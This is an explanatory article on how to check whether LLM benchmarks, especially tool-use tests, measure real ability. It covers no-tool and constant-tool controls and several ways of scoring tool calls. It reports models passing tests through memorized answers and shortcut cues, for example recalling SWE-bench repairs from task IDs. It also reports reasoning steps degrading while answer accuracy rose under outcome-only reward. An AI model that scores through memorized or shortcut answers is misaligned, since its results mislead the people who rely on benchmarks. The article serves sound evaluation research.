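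MultiNLI is old and widely available, so the models might have memorized it. To check, the researchers used two other models to write new items that none of the tested models could have seen, with hypotheses based on sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed the style of MultiNLI, and others were written under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight tested models still kept more on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes cue words such as "not", the order reversed for all seven models they tested this way. Shortcuts therefore explain the pattern better than memorization does.

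The models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right when all the words were in place. They can evidently do this kind of inference, at least on fairly easy sentences. But a MultiNLI score can't show how often they did it on that test, because a model that relies on cues and a model that compares the sentences can get similar scores.

A good score on partial input doesn't always come from a flaw in how the test questions were written. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions. Six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they already knew the biomedical facts. Relying on that knowledge would be a shortcut in a test of reading, though acceptable in a test of medical knowledge.

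### Faulty and memorized coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem reported in a real open-source project. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and must fix the problem. A program then checks the fix with tests the model has not seen. This seems much harder to cheat than a multiple-choice question because the code has to work. Developers widely used the benchmark to compare their best models until February 2026, when OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that they stop.

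OpenAI had found two faults that push scores in opposite directions, one of which makes correct solutions fail. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

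The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of those could be solved fairly, an excellent programmer who had never seen the tasks would score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. (The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, since o3 could solve them.)

The other fault produces false passes. The projects are public, so the repairs can end up in a model's training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and repair, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. This is an extreme form of removal, because no model could work out a repair from that number alone.

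GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. A test that requires an unstated name rewards memory of the original repair, because a competent solver who has not seen that repair will fail.

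OpenAI did not measure how many points memorization had added to any model's score. It switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder cases of memorization. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model tests, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

### Inspecting the reasoning steps

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, even when it is given the whole question and has not memorized the answer. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) describes a model that had to pick the smallest of three game consoles in a photo. The model correctly chose the middle console after writing that it was larger than the others.

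The CRYSTAL benchmark scores a model's written steps as well as its answer. Each of its 6,372 questions about images has a list of reference steps, with an average of 11.6 steps per question. To create these lists, four models were given the correct answer and wrote candidate steps, a program merged the duplicates, and a fifth model and a human checked the result. To score a new model, a program converts every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matches the model's steps to reference steps that are similar enough. Precision is the share of the model's steps that are matched, and recall is the share of reference steps that are matched. Match F1 combines the two in the same way as an F1 over tool calls.

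If a model writes five steps, four of which match, and the reference has ten, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4:

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53

Accuracy and Match F1 ranked the 20 models differently. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 58.0%, but six models had a higher F1 than its 0.612. One of them was Gemma3-4B, a small model that got only 28.7% of the answers right. Nearly all the models had much higher precision than recall. GPT-5 wrote an average of 5.3 steps per question, and 92.5% of them matched reference steps, but they covered only 47.9% of the reference steps.

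Barrios and Jin read this as a sign that models leave out parts of the reasoning. They argue that full coverage is possible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 76.5%. But Gemini wrote 17.1 steps per question, so the comparison may mostly show that longer answers cover more. A model that solves a problem correctly in five steps loses marks against a reference with twelve. The matching is also generous. A human checked 100 pairs of steps and rejected 16 of the 53 that the program had accepted as equivalent. The researchers deliberately included many borderline pairs, so the error rate in normal use is probably lower.

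A training experiment gives better evidence that a model's answers can improve while its reasoning steps get worse. Barrios and Jin trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with rewards for correct answers but none for its reasoning steps. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.3%, while Match F1 fell from 0.480 to 0.429. When the reward for a correct answer also depended on the steps, and training moved from easier to harder questions, accuracy reached 47.5% and F1 reached 0.633.

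*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) checks numbers instead of comparing sentences. Its benchmark, EngTrace, consists of 150 small programs that generate engineering problems, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor, with varying values. Each program also calculates every intermediate quantity on the way to the answer, and these quantities are the milestones. A model reaches a milestone if it states the value to within 0.5%, and a language model judges the milestones that this comparison misses. Milestone coverage is the share of milestones the model reached.

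The table shows four of the 11 models, with all figures in percent. The last column gives the share of correct answers in which a program found an incorrect written calculation.

| Model | Final answers | Milestones | Correct answers with a flagged calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8 | 89.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 92.2 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 23.2 |
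| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | 81.2 | 14.7 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have nearly the same final-answer accuracy, but the program flagged calculations in far more of Claude's correct answers. An expert reviewed 189 of the program's flags and confirmed 171 as real mistakes. The flag rates depend on how much arithmetic a model writes out. Qwen3-235B-2507 showed about three times as many calculations per answer as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

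Milestones also measure partial progress in solutions that end in a wrong answer. Wrong answers from the four least accurate models still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones. Many of these models' failures came late in a mostly sound solution, but scoring only the answer gives them the same mark as a failure to understand the problem.

Both measures can misjudge a solution. Milestone coverage gives no credit for a valid method that bypasses the expected quantities, and it can give full credit to a solution that contains an error. The checks for flawed steps also miss most of them. In a validation study with other models, the arithmetic check and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers. Misstated rules were especially hard to detect. When the researchers planted 60 of them in solutions with correct answers, the automatic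 checks flagged none, and four language-model judges identified at most about a third as errors.

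## Checking whether the questions need the tools

Researchers exposed weak reading tests by taking away text that a model should have needed. In a tool-calling test, the thing to take away is the tool. A full check has six steps, and the first two cost almost nothing:

1. Work out the score of a model that always gives the commonest answer.
2. Score an agent that does nothing.
3. Put the questions to real models without tools (the no-tool control).
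4. Let the models call tools that always return the same empty result (the constant-tool control).
5. Compare the runs question by question.
6. Drop or rewrite the questions that models can answer without the tools.

### The commonest answer

This step needs only the answer key. In the invented test about disconnected lines, 90 of the 100 answers are "no", so a model that always answers "no" scores 90%, and any score up to that may not be evidence of skill. The same check applies to multiple-choice tests. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 four-option questions about the chemistry simulator PHREEQC. Option A is correct for 63 of them, so a model that always picks A scores 31.5%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

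It's also worth computing the floor for each type of question. Suppose a test has 50 questions about disconnecting lines, all with the answer "no", and 50 about adding heavy loads, all with the answer "yes". The overall floor is 50%, but a model can score 100% by using only the question type.

Models also choose some letters more often than others. Without tools, GPT-5.4 chose B on 109 of the 200 PHREEQC questions, although B was correct on only 47. Choosing letters at random in the same proportions as GPT-5.4 would score about 24%, and GPT-5.4 scored 27%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 25%, but it scored 42%, so it could evidently recall or work out some of the answers. Shuffling the options between repeated runs keeps a bias toward one letter from being mistaken for knowledge.

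### An agent that does nothing

A do-nothing agent, which makes no calls and returns an empty reply, should score zero but sometimes scores higher. τ-bench tests agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop, and checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right end state is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks are impossible in this way. A do-nothing agent passes all of them, so it scores higher on the airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

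Impossible requests still belong in such a test, because a good agent has to refuse them. The scoring could require the agent to look up the ticket's rules and tell the customer that the change isn't possible. The line 12 test could have a similar fault if the program that reads the answers treated an empty reply as "no".

It is also useful to test an agent that copies the whole database into its reply. This agent passes another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its shop tasks, because τ-bench only checks whether the replies to those tasks contain a certain piece of text from the database.

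Both findings come from a checklist that Zhu and colleagues wrote for builders of agent benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that a passing score shows that the agent solved the task. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

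The checklist also recommends an automatic solver that carries out the correct solution to each task. For a tool-calling test, this means running the reference chain, which should score 100%. If it doesn't, some tasks are broken, and a low score without tools would be weak evidence that they need the tools. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed.

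### The same model without tools

In the no-tool control, the same model answers the same questions without tools. In the PHREEQC test, a model with tools writes an input file, runs the simulator, reads the output and saves a letter as its answer within 24 steps. Without tools, it sees only the question and either answers immediately or reasons in writing first. Scores in the table are percentages of the 200 questions, and gains are measured from the better of the two no-tool scores.

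| Model | No tools, immediate answer | No tools, written reasoning | With simulator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | +41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | +41.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | +37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | +15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | −17.0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the immediate answers as just above the 31.5% floor, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were below it. Written reasoning changed the scores by at most 8 points in either direction, even though Sonnet wrote 140 times as much text. Written reasoning still belongs in the control because a model with tools can think between calls. If the model without tools has to answer immediately, the measured benefit of the tools will include any benefit from the extra thinking.

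A rough correction for guessing turns these scores into an estimate of how many questions a model can really answer unaided. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For Opus, k is (0.42 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 23%. For GPT-5.4's immediate answers, it is under 3%. The true shares are probably lower, since a model that can rule out one or two options will guess right more often than chance.

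Gemini 3 Flash's loss had more to do with the setup than with the questions. It used up its steps searching the file that held the simulator's output, and gave no answer on 150 of the 200 questions. When the output appeared in the conversation instead, cut to 100,000 characters, the model scored 47.0%, 6.5 points above its better no-tool score. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also did better this way, by 9.5 and 7.5 points. A builder who tried only one way of showing the output could easily misjudge how much the simulator helps.

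Gains from tools can also differ between subjects in the same test. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 259 science tasks. Each task has several sub-questions, and a model must get all of them right. Tools raised the average success rate from 23.3% to 28.3%. The gain was 2.5 points in physics, 3.7 in materials science, 7.0 in chemistry and 8.4 in the life sciences, where many tasks require searching a database. There were only 32 life-science tasks, so a gain of 8.4 points means that each model solved fewer than three more tasks on average.

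A small gain from tools could mean that the questions don't need them or that the models can't use them well enough, and the no-tool control can't distinguish between these explanations. The first may partly explain the physics results, since a model can often do a physics calculation in its reply. In materials science, the models succeeded on only 19.0% of tasks even with tools, so poor tool use is at least as plausible.

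### Tools that return nothing useful

Removing the tools takes away the information they return, but it also means the model no longer has to read tool descriptions, write calls in the right format or decide when to stop. The constant-tool control keeps those tasks and removes only the information.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, ran this control on six open models with questions about molecules, graphs, music, financial tables and mathematics. Every tool returned "no information", regardless of the input. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent.

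| Questions and model | Reasoning, no tools | Empty tools | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, Qwen3-8B | 52 | 44 | 92 |
| Molecules, Phi-4 | 57 | 51 | 75 |
| Financial tables, Gemma-3-12B | 71 | 29 | 61 |
| Financial tables, Phi-4 | 75 | 53 | 57 |
| Mathematics, Gemma-3-12B | 85 | 84 | 86 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-30B | 80 | 65 | 64 |

The tools' results clearly mattered on the molecule questions. In mathematics, these two models did about as well with a calculator that returned nothing as with a working one, so their scores there are almost no evidence of whether they can use a calculator.

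The financial tables show why the no-tool control isn't enough. Both models did worse with working tools than without tools, which suggests that the tools were useless. The change in accuracy splits into the cost of handling the tools and the value of their results:

Phi-4: 57 − 75 = (53 − 75) + (57 − 53) = −22 + 4

Gemma-3-12B: 61 − 71 = (29 − 71) + (61 − 29) = −42 + 32

So the results helped Phi-4 little but Gemma a lot. The 32 points are probably too high, though. On the table questions, four of the six models kept calling the empty tools until they ran out of calls, in 17% to 68% of each model's runs. A model that does this scores lower than one that stops calling the tools and works out the answer itself. Anyone using this control should therefore report how many runs ended at the call limit.

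The choice of constant also affects the score. If `read_lowest_voltage` always returned 0.97, a model that trusted it would always say "no" and get 90 of the 100 line questions right. A message such as "no information" avoids this.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also printed the tool's result in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to call anything. On the molecule questions, Phi-4 then scored 98%, compared with 75% when it had to make the call. So Phi-4 could answer nearly all the questions when given the tool's result, and it was losing points because it often didn't call the tool. On the music questions, no model got above 60% even with the result supplied, because the music tools were often wrong. They gave the correct key for only 63% of the questions about key.

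How often a model calls a tool can also depend on a detail of the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61% under the other four wordings. Someone who tested only the first wording might conclude that the tools make no difference.

### Comparing the runs question by question

Two runs with the same accuracy can succeed on different questions. On each question, a model can be right both with and without tools, wrong both times, right only with tools, or right only without them. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted these four outcomes for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two models that write code to crop or measure images. For the no-tool runs, they told the same models not to write code. Their results cover only questions on which the model called a tool. The table compares these results,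 in percentages, with those for PHREEQC, where the no-tool run consists of immediate answers.

| Model | Right both times | Wrong both times | Right only with tools | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Thyme | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (PHREEQC) | 35.0 | 9.5 | 48.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (PHREEQC) | 32.0 | 11.0 | 52.0 | 5.0 |
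| GPT-5.4 (PHREEQC) | 17.5 | 18.0 | 55.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (PHREEQC) | 15.5 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.1 (PHREEQC) | 23.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |

The gain in accuracy is the fourth column minus the fifth. Using tools lost DeepEyesV2 as many correct answers as it gained, and more than half of its tool calls were on questions it also got right without them. In one example, a model was asked what a glove in a photo was made of. It wrote code that only reloaded the photo, then answered. A model without tools got the question right on its first try. A score for tool calls would count this call even though it didn't help answer the question.

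Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model on similar data without examples of tool use. Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by this model or by DeepEyesV2 without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures are higher than a single control would give, because a question counts if either control solved it, even by luck. Still, on these image tests, a good score with tools is weak evidence that the tools were needed.

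A further experiment removed the returned results from the models' finished runs but kept the calls, then let the models answer again. DeepEyesV2's score on MathVerse, a test of math problems with diagrams, fell only from 52.2% to 48.0%. Removing the calls instead of the results lowered it to 40.2%. The model apparently depended more on seeing its own calls than on seeing their results.

On PHREEQC, by contrast, the five stronger models gained 62 to 110 correct answers with the simulator and lost 10 to 32. Zhang and colleagues take the losses as a sign that tools can damage answers a model already had. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that being right without tools made no difference to success with them. Opus answered 84 questions correctly without tools and failed 16.5% of all questions with them. At that rate it would lose about 14 of the 84, and it lost 14. The same calculation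 predicts 12 losses for Sonnet (it had 10), 15 for GPT-5.4 (19), 25 for GPT-5.2 (24) and 36 for GPT-5.1 (32).

Many of the "lost" answers were therefore probably lucky guesses. For others, the models may have been able to answer correctly without tools but failed to use that knowledge once they had a simulator. Running the no-tool control several times would help to tell these cases apart, because a model that isn't guessing should get the question right nearly every time.

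### Dropping or rewriting questions

The last step is to deal with questions that models answer correctly without tools, but a single correct answer is poor grounds for dropping a question. If four models each guess once at a good four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. A test builder who dropped every question that any model got right could therefore lose most of the good ones to guessing. If a model has to be right in all five runs with shuffled options, the chance of passing by guessing falls to 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand.

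How to fix a question depends on how the models answered it without tools. The test's builder can remove a value that appears in the prompt, or replace a well-known value with a fictional or private one. A question that needs only easy arithmetic can stay as a control that the model should answer without calling a tool, but it shouldn't count as evidence of tool use.

Filtering by difficulty doesn't ensure that questions need tools, because some hard questions can be answered by reasoning alone. Shen and colleagues started with about 5,000 candidate tasks and discarded those on which four leading models averaged more than 50%. They then ran the remaining tasks with the tools and kept only those with a complete working solution. This removed many easy tasks and some broken ones, but GPT-5 still solved 32.3% of the final set without tools.

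It's also better to filter the questions with models that aren't being ranked. Otherwise the test contains only questions that the filtering models happened to get wrong, which gives the other models an advantage.

### Questions about a changed system

A simulation question usually asks what happens after a change, such as disconnecting line 12. The builder can run the simulator with and without the change, and keep the question only if the answers differ. Zhu and colleagues give the same advice for tests of code. The ReLU function returns zero for every negative number, so testing it only with negative numbers can't distinguish it from a program that always returns zero.

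In the invented test, the intact network is within its limits, so the answer before any change is always "no". The builder would therefore keep only the ten questions whose answer is "yes". But a model that always answers "yes" would then score 100%, so the builder also needs questions whose answer starts as "yes" and becomes "no". For example, a heavily loaded network might have a lowest voltage of 0.94, below the 0.95 limit, and switching on a capacitor bank (equipment that supports the voltage) might raise it to 0.96. The answer to "Does any voltage fall below the limit?" would then change from "yes" to "no".

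With ten questions of each kind, always answering "yes" or always answering "no" scores 50%, and simulating the unchanged system scores zero. A model could still score 100% by simulating the unchanged system and giving the opposite answer, if it learned that the answers always change. Adding 20 questions whose answers stay the same, half "yes" and half "no", lowers that strategy's score to 50%. The builder should score those 20 separately, because a model can get them right without making the change.

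Asking for the voltage itself leaves less room for guessing. If the plausible values run from 0.90 to 1.00 and the test accepts answers within 0.005 of the right one, a random guess is correct about 10% of the time. If the test accepts only answers within 0.0005, that falls to 1%. But many models would probably guess a typical value, such as 0.97, rather than a random one, so correct values near it are still fairly easy to guess.

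The right tolerance depends on which mistakes the question should catch. For their financial tables, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski accepted any answer within 1% of the correct value, among other rules for rounding. A 1% tolerance is reasonable for a growth rate, but if the correct voltage is 0.970, it accepts anything from about 0.960 to 0.980, so a model that didn't disconnect the line and reported 0.978 would pass. The tolerance should be smaller than the gap between the changed and unchanged values, but larger than the differences that rounding or a valid choice of solver settings can produce. If no tolerance meets both conditions, the question needs a change that has a larger effect on the answer.

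### Questions that resist shortcuts from the start

Some test builders generate questions that leave very little to guess or remember. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* with a program called FuncBenchGen. The program first draws a dependency graph, which shows which functions need the results of others. It then gives every function a meaningless name, such as `func_yep`, and every variable a random three-digit value. The model sees the list of functions and a few starting values, but not the graph, and has to find the value of one target variable.

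Suppose the target comes from function C, which needs the output of B, which needs the output of A. The model must work out this order from the types of the inputs and outputs. It can't skip A and make up an input for B, because a function given any wrong input returns a random wrong value. The program creates new questions for each evaluation, so the answers can't be in the training data. A blind guess at a three-digit number is right about once in 900 tries.

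The results suggest that the design works. For every model tested, successful runs averaged at least as many calls as the question required, whether that was 5, 10 or 20. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the questions requiring 5 calls, 38.2% of those requiring 10 and 15.0% of those requiring 20. GPT-4.1 solved 12.0%, 2.2% and 0.2%.

FuncBenchGen can also add functions that the model doesn't need. These are most distracting when they accept the same types of values as the necessary functions. The whole approach makes the test less realistic. A model that can trace values through `func_yep` may still not know which simulation to run to answer an engineer's question.

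Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, keep realistic tools and search for shortcuts instead. They draw a graph of chemistry tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second can use the first one's output. Each multi-step question starts as a path through this graph. A program tries every shorter path and checks whether any of them includes all the tools marked as required. If one does, the researchers rewrite or remove the question. The search is quick because no question has more than seven calls.

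For example, a reference chain might look up a compound by name, convert the result to another notation, standardize it and calculate its molecular weight. If the last tool also accepts the output of the first, the search finds the shorter path of two calls. The researchers then run each remaining question with only the expected tools available. They check that the main tool gets the right input and returns the reference result, and that the final answer matches that result.

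This search looks only for paths that include every required tool, so it can miss a different tool that makes one of them unnecessary. It also considers only paths that use tools, but a model may be able to answer some questions from its training, such as the molecular weight of aspirin. Only a no-tool control would identify those questions.

### Need depends on the model

Whether a question needs a tool can depend on which model answers it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without a calculator. They counted a problem as needing the tool if the model got it wrong at least once. By this rule, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 14% of the problems, Qwen3-4B for 21%, Llama-3.1-8B for 41% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%.

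The four models each needed a search tool for 26% to 31% of 817 factual questions, but not for the same ones. A list of "questions that need search" made with one model would have been wrong for the others.

The rule is strict. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so it will often count as needing a calculator under this rule. Sun and colleagues used a more lenient rule, under which one success without the tool is enough. Neither rule is correct for every purpose, but an engineer who relies on the answer would probably want the strict one.

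Whether a model needs a tool is also a separate question from whether the tool helps. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares runs in which a model never calls a tool with runs in which it always does. It finds that calls can lower performance where the model already does well without them.

The models' calls matched their needs poorly. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call the calculator on 1,559 problems where it needed to, and Qwen3-8B called it on 1,526 problems where it didn't need to. A test that expected a call on every problem would give Qwen3-8B credit for those unnecessary calls.

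For questions that test calculations or well-known facts, evaluators have to repeat the no-tool control for every new model and should report the result beside that model's score with tools. Questions about a private account balance or a randomly generated network still need tools as models improve, because even a more capable model has no access to those values without them.

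## Computing a tool-chain F1

Once the questions need the tools, a test builder can score the tool calls themselves. Several teams have published an F1 for tool calls, under names such as Tool F1, node F1 and Tool-Calling F1. These scores share a basic formula but differ in what counts as a match and in how they combine results across questions. The same run of the line 12 task can score 1.00 under one version and 0.75 under another.

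### Precision, recall and F1

A program compares the calls in the model's trace with those in the reference chain and counts the matches. Then

precision = matches / calls made

recall = matches / calls expected

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × matches / (calls made + calls expected)

Unexpected calls lower precision, and missing calls lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays close to the lower one. *FinMCP-Bench* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 65 financial tools, and some of its questions need only one. A model that called all 65 on such a question would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/65. The ordinary average of these is 0.51, but F1 is 2 × 1 / (65 + 1), or 0.03.

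The table gives scores for seven invented runs of the line 12 task, based only on function names. The two extra checks in the fifth run are `get_line_status`, which confirms that line 12 is out of service, and `check_convergence`, which confirms that the power flow found a solution.

| Run | Calls made | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four expected calls | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
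| All except `run_power_flow` | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Only `load_network` and `read_lowest_voltage` | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| No calls | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All four, plus two extra checks | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All four, but simulating before disconnecting the line | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four, but ignoring the result | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

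Only the run with no tool calls scores 0. The second run scores 0.86 even though it never simulated anything. The last two runs score 1, although one simulated the intact network and the other ignored the simulation when answering.

Some metrics measure only one of the two parts of F1, precision or recall, and you can't tell which from their names. In DeepEval, a library for testing language-model applications, a Tool Correctness score of 1 means that every tool the model used was correct. This is a kind of precision, and by that description the second run scores 1. Tool Call Accuracy, a metric listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, divides the number of correct calls by the number of reference calls. This is recall, so the second run scores 0.75.

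### Counting repeated calls

The Tool F1 in FinMCP-Bench compares two sets of tool names, so each name counts once however often the model calls the tool. *m&m's* (2024), an earlier test of planning with tools for images and other media, also compares sets. Comparing sets suits a test of whether a model can choose the right tools, and it doesn't penalize a model for retrying a failed call.

A set can't show that a repetition is missing, though. Suppose the question asks how much the lowest voltage drops when line 12 goes out of service. The reference chain then needs two simulations, one before and one after the change:

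1. `load_network`
2. `run_power_flow`
3. `read_lowest_voltage`
4. `disconnect_line`
5. `run_power_flow`
6. `read_lowest_voltage`

A model that simulates only after disconnecting the line makes four calls and uses all four tool names, so its set-based F1 is 1.00 even though it never obtained the first voltage.

A multiset, or bag, keeps count of repetitions. To find the matches, the program takes the smaller of each name's counts in the trace and the reference chain, and adds these up. Here it gives four matches, so F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.80. *ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this multiset overlap as part of a training reward.

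Multiset scoring also penalizes unnecessary repeats. If the careful model in the fifth run had checked its work by simulating and reading the voltage again, it would have scored 1.00 by sets and 0.80 by multisets. That penalty makes sense if each call costs money or changes something, but it makes less sense for a quick, harmless check.

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures tool selection at both levels in its Tool-Calling F1 and separately scores the absence of duplicate calls. Qwen-3.5-9B got a perfect 1.000 for avoiding duplicates but only 0.109 on the F1. A model that makes very few calls has little chance to repeat one, so a measure of efficiency cannot replace a measure of recall.

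### Matching the arguments

A model that disconnects line 21 instead of line 12 still gets full marks when only tool names are compared. If the arguments must match too, `disconnect_line(21)` no longer counts, so the run has three matches and its F1 falls to 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

Exact matching can also reject correct calls, since "New York" and "NY" are different strings. For this reason, *m&m's* puts scores for argument values in an appendix and warns about free text. Its main results include an F1 over argument names, where each item is a tool name and the names of its arguments. This score would show whether `disconnect_line` received a line number, but not whether the number was 12.

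One of several compromises is to give partial credit. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models can judge tool calls, gives a call 1 point if its argument names are exactly those expected, half a point if it has all of them plus others, and none if any are missing.

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a library that lets the test builder choose whether to compare names only, require identical arguments, or require a subset. The subset rule accepts a call that contains every reference argument, even if it has others too. This allows harmless additions such as an output format, but it would also allow `disconnect_line(line=12, delay_minutes=60)`, where the added delay leaves the line in service during the simulation. When a builder changes the default rule, AuditKIT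 adds a suffix to the score's name so nobody averages scores computed in different ways.

A third approach looks at what the calls do. Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ComplexFuncBench*, test models on 1,000 travel requests using functions from Booking.com. They accept a call as equivalent to a reference call if it meets any of three conditions:

- the two calls are identical
- both calls return the same response
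- GPT-4o judges that they mean the same thing

Under the second condition, a hotel search with `adults=1` is the same as one without that argument if the default is one adult. This works well for searches but is riskier for calls that change something. If the simulator returned "done" for every disconnection, calls to disconnect line 12 and line 21 would appear equivalent.

In a simulation test, most arguments are numbers or identifiers, so exact matching is a sensible default once the program has converted units and filled in default values. Looser rules are better kept for free text, such as search queries.

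### Pairing each call only once

If a model makes the same correct call five times, only one of the five should match a single reference call. Some formulas don't ensure this. *ARCHER* (2026), a method for training small models to reason with a calculator, defines precision as the share of calls that match some reference call. By this definition alone, all five copies would count, and precision would be 1 instead of 0.2. *ARCHER* limits the problem by also requiring matching calls to be in the same position in the chain.

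Even with one-to-one pairing, the result can depend on how the program forms the pairs. Suppose the reference chain has two simulations and the builder uses the subset rule:

- Reference A: `run_power_flow(network="north")`
- Reference B: `run_power_flow(network="north", solver="newton")`

A model makes exactly these two calls, but in the opposite order. Its first call, with the solver, contains all the arguments of both A and B, so it fits either. A greedy program takes the first reference call that fits, which is A. The model's second call fits only A, which is already taken, so the program finds one match and F1 is 0.5. Pairing the first call with B and the second with A gives two matches and an F1 of 1.

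AuditKIT avoids this error by using maximum bipartite matching, which finds the most valid pairs possible. Arora and colleagues examined the code of other tools and found greedy pairing in BFCL, DeepEval and the agentevals library. RAGAS sorts the calls and compares them as sets. Greedy pairing can find fewer matches than maximum matching only if a call can fit more than one kind of reference call. It finds just as many when the rule compares only names or requires identical arguments.

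ComplexFuncBench also uses an algorithm to find the best overall pairing, but applies it earlier. At each step, a program converts the calls to numerical representations of their text and pairs the most similar ones. It then checks whether the calls in each pair are equivalent. A correct call could therefore fail if its text resembled a different reference call more closely.

### Scoring the order

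The sixth run scores 1.00 because an ordinary F1 ignores order. A common way to account for order is to find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of calls that appear in the same order in both sequences, even if other calls come between them. The sixth run loads the network, simulates, disconnects the line and reads the voltage. Its longest common subsequence with the reference chain has three calls, for example `load_network`, `disconnect_line` and `read_lowest_voltage`. Dividing three by the four expected calls gives 0.75.

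*MTU-Bench* (2024) scored tool order this way, but later work uses different denominators. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a study of agents that follow customer-service workflows, divides by the number of reference calls. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) divides by the length of the longer sequence. The run with two extra checks scores 1.00 with the reference-call denominator and 0.67 with the longer-sequence denominator.

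Verma and colleagues use a stricter method that compares the sequences position by position. If a model calls `get_line_status` first and then makes the four expected calls in order, every expected call is one place late and the score is 0, even though the longest common subsequence still contains all four.

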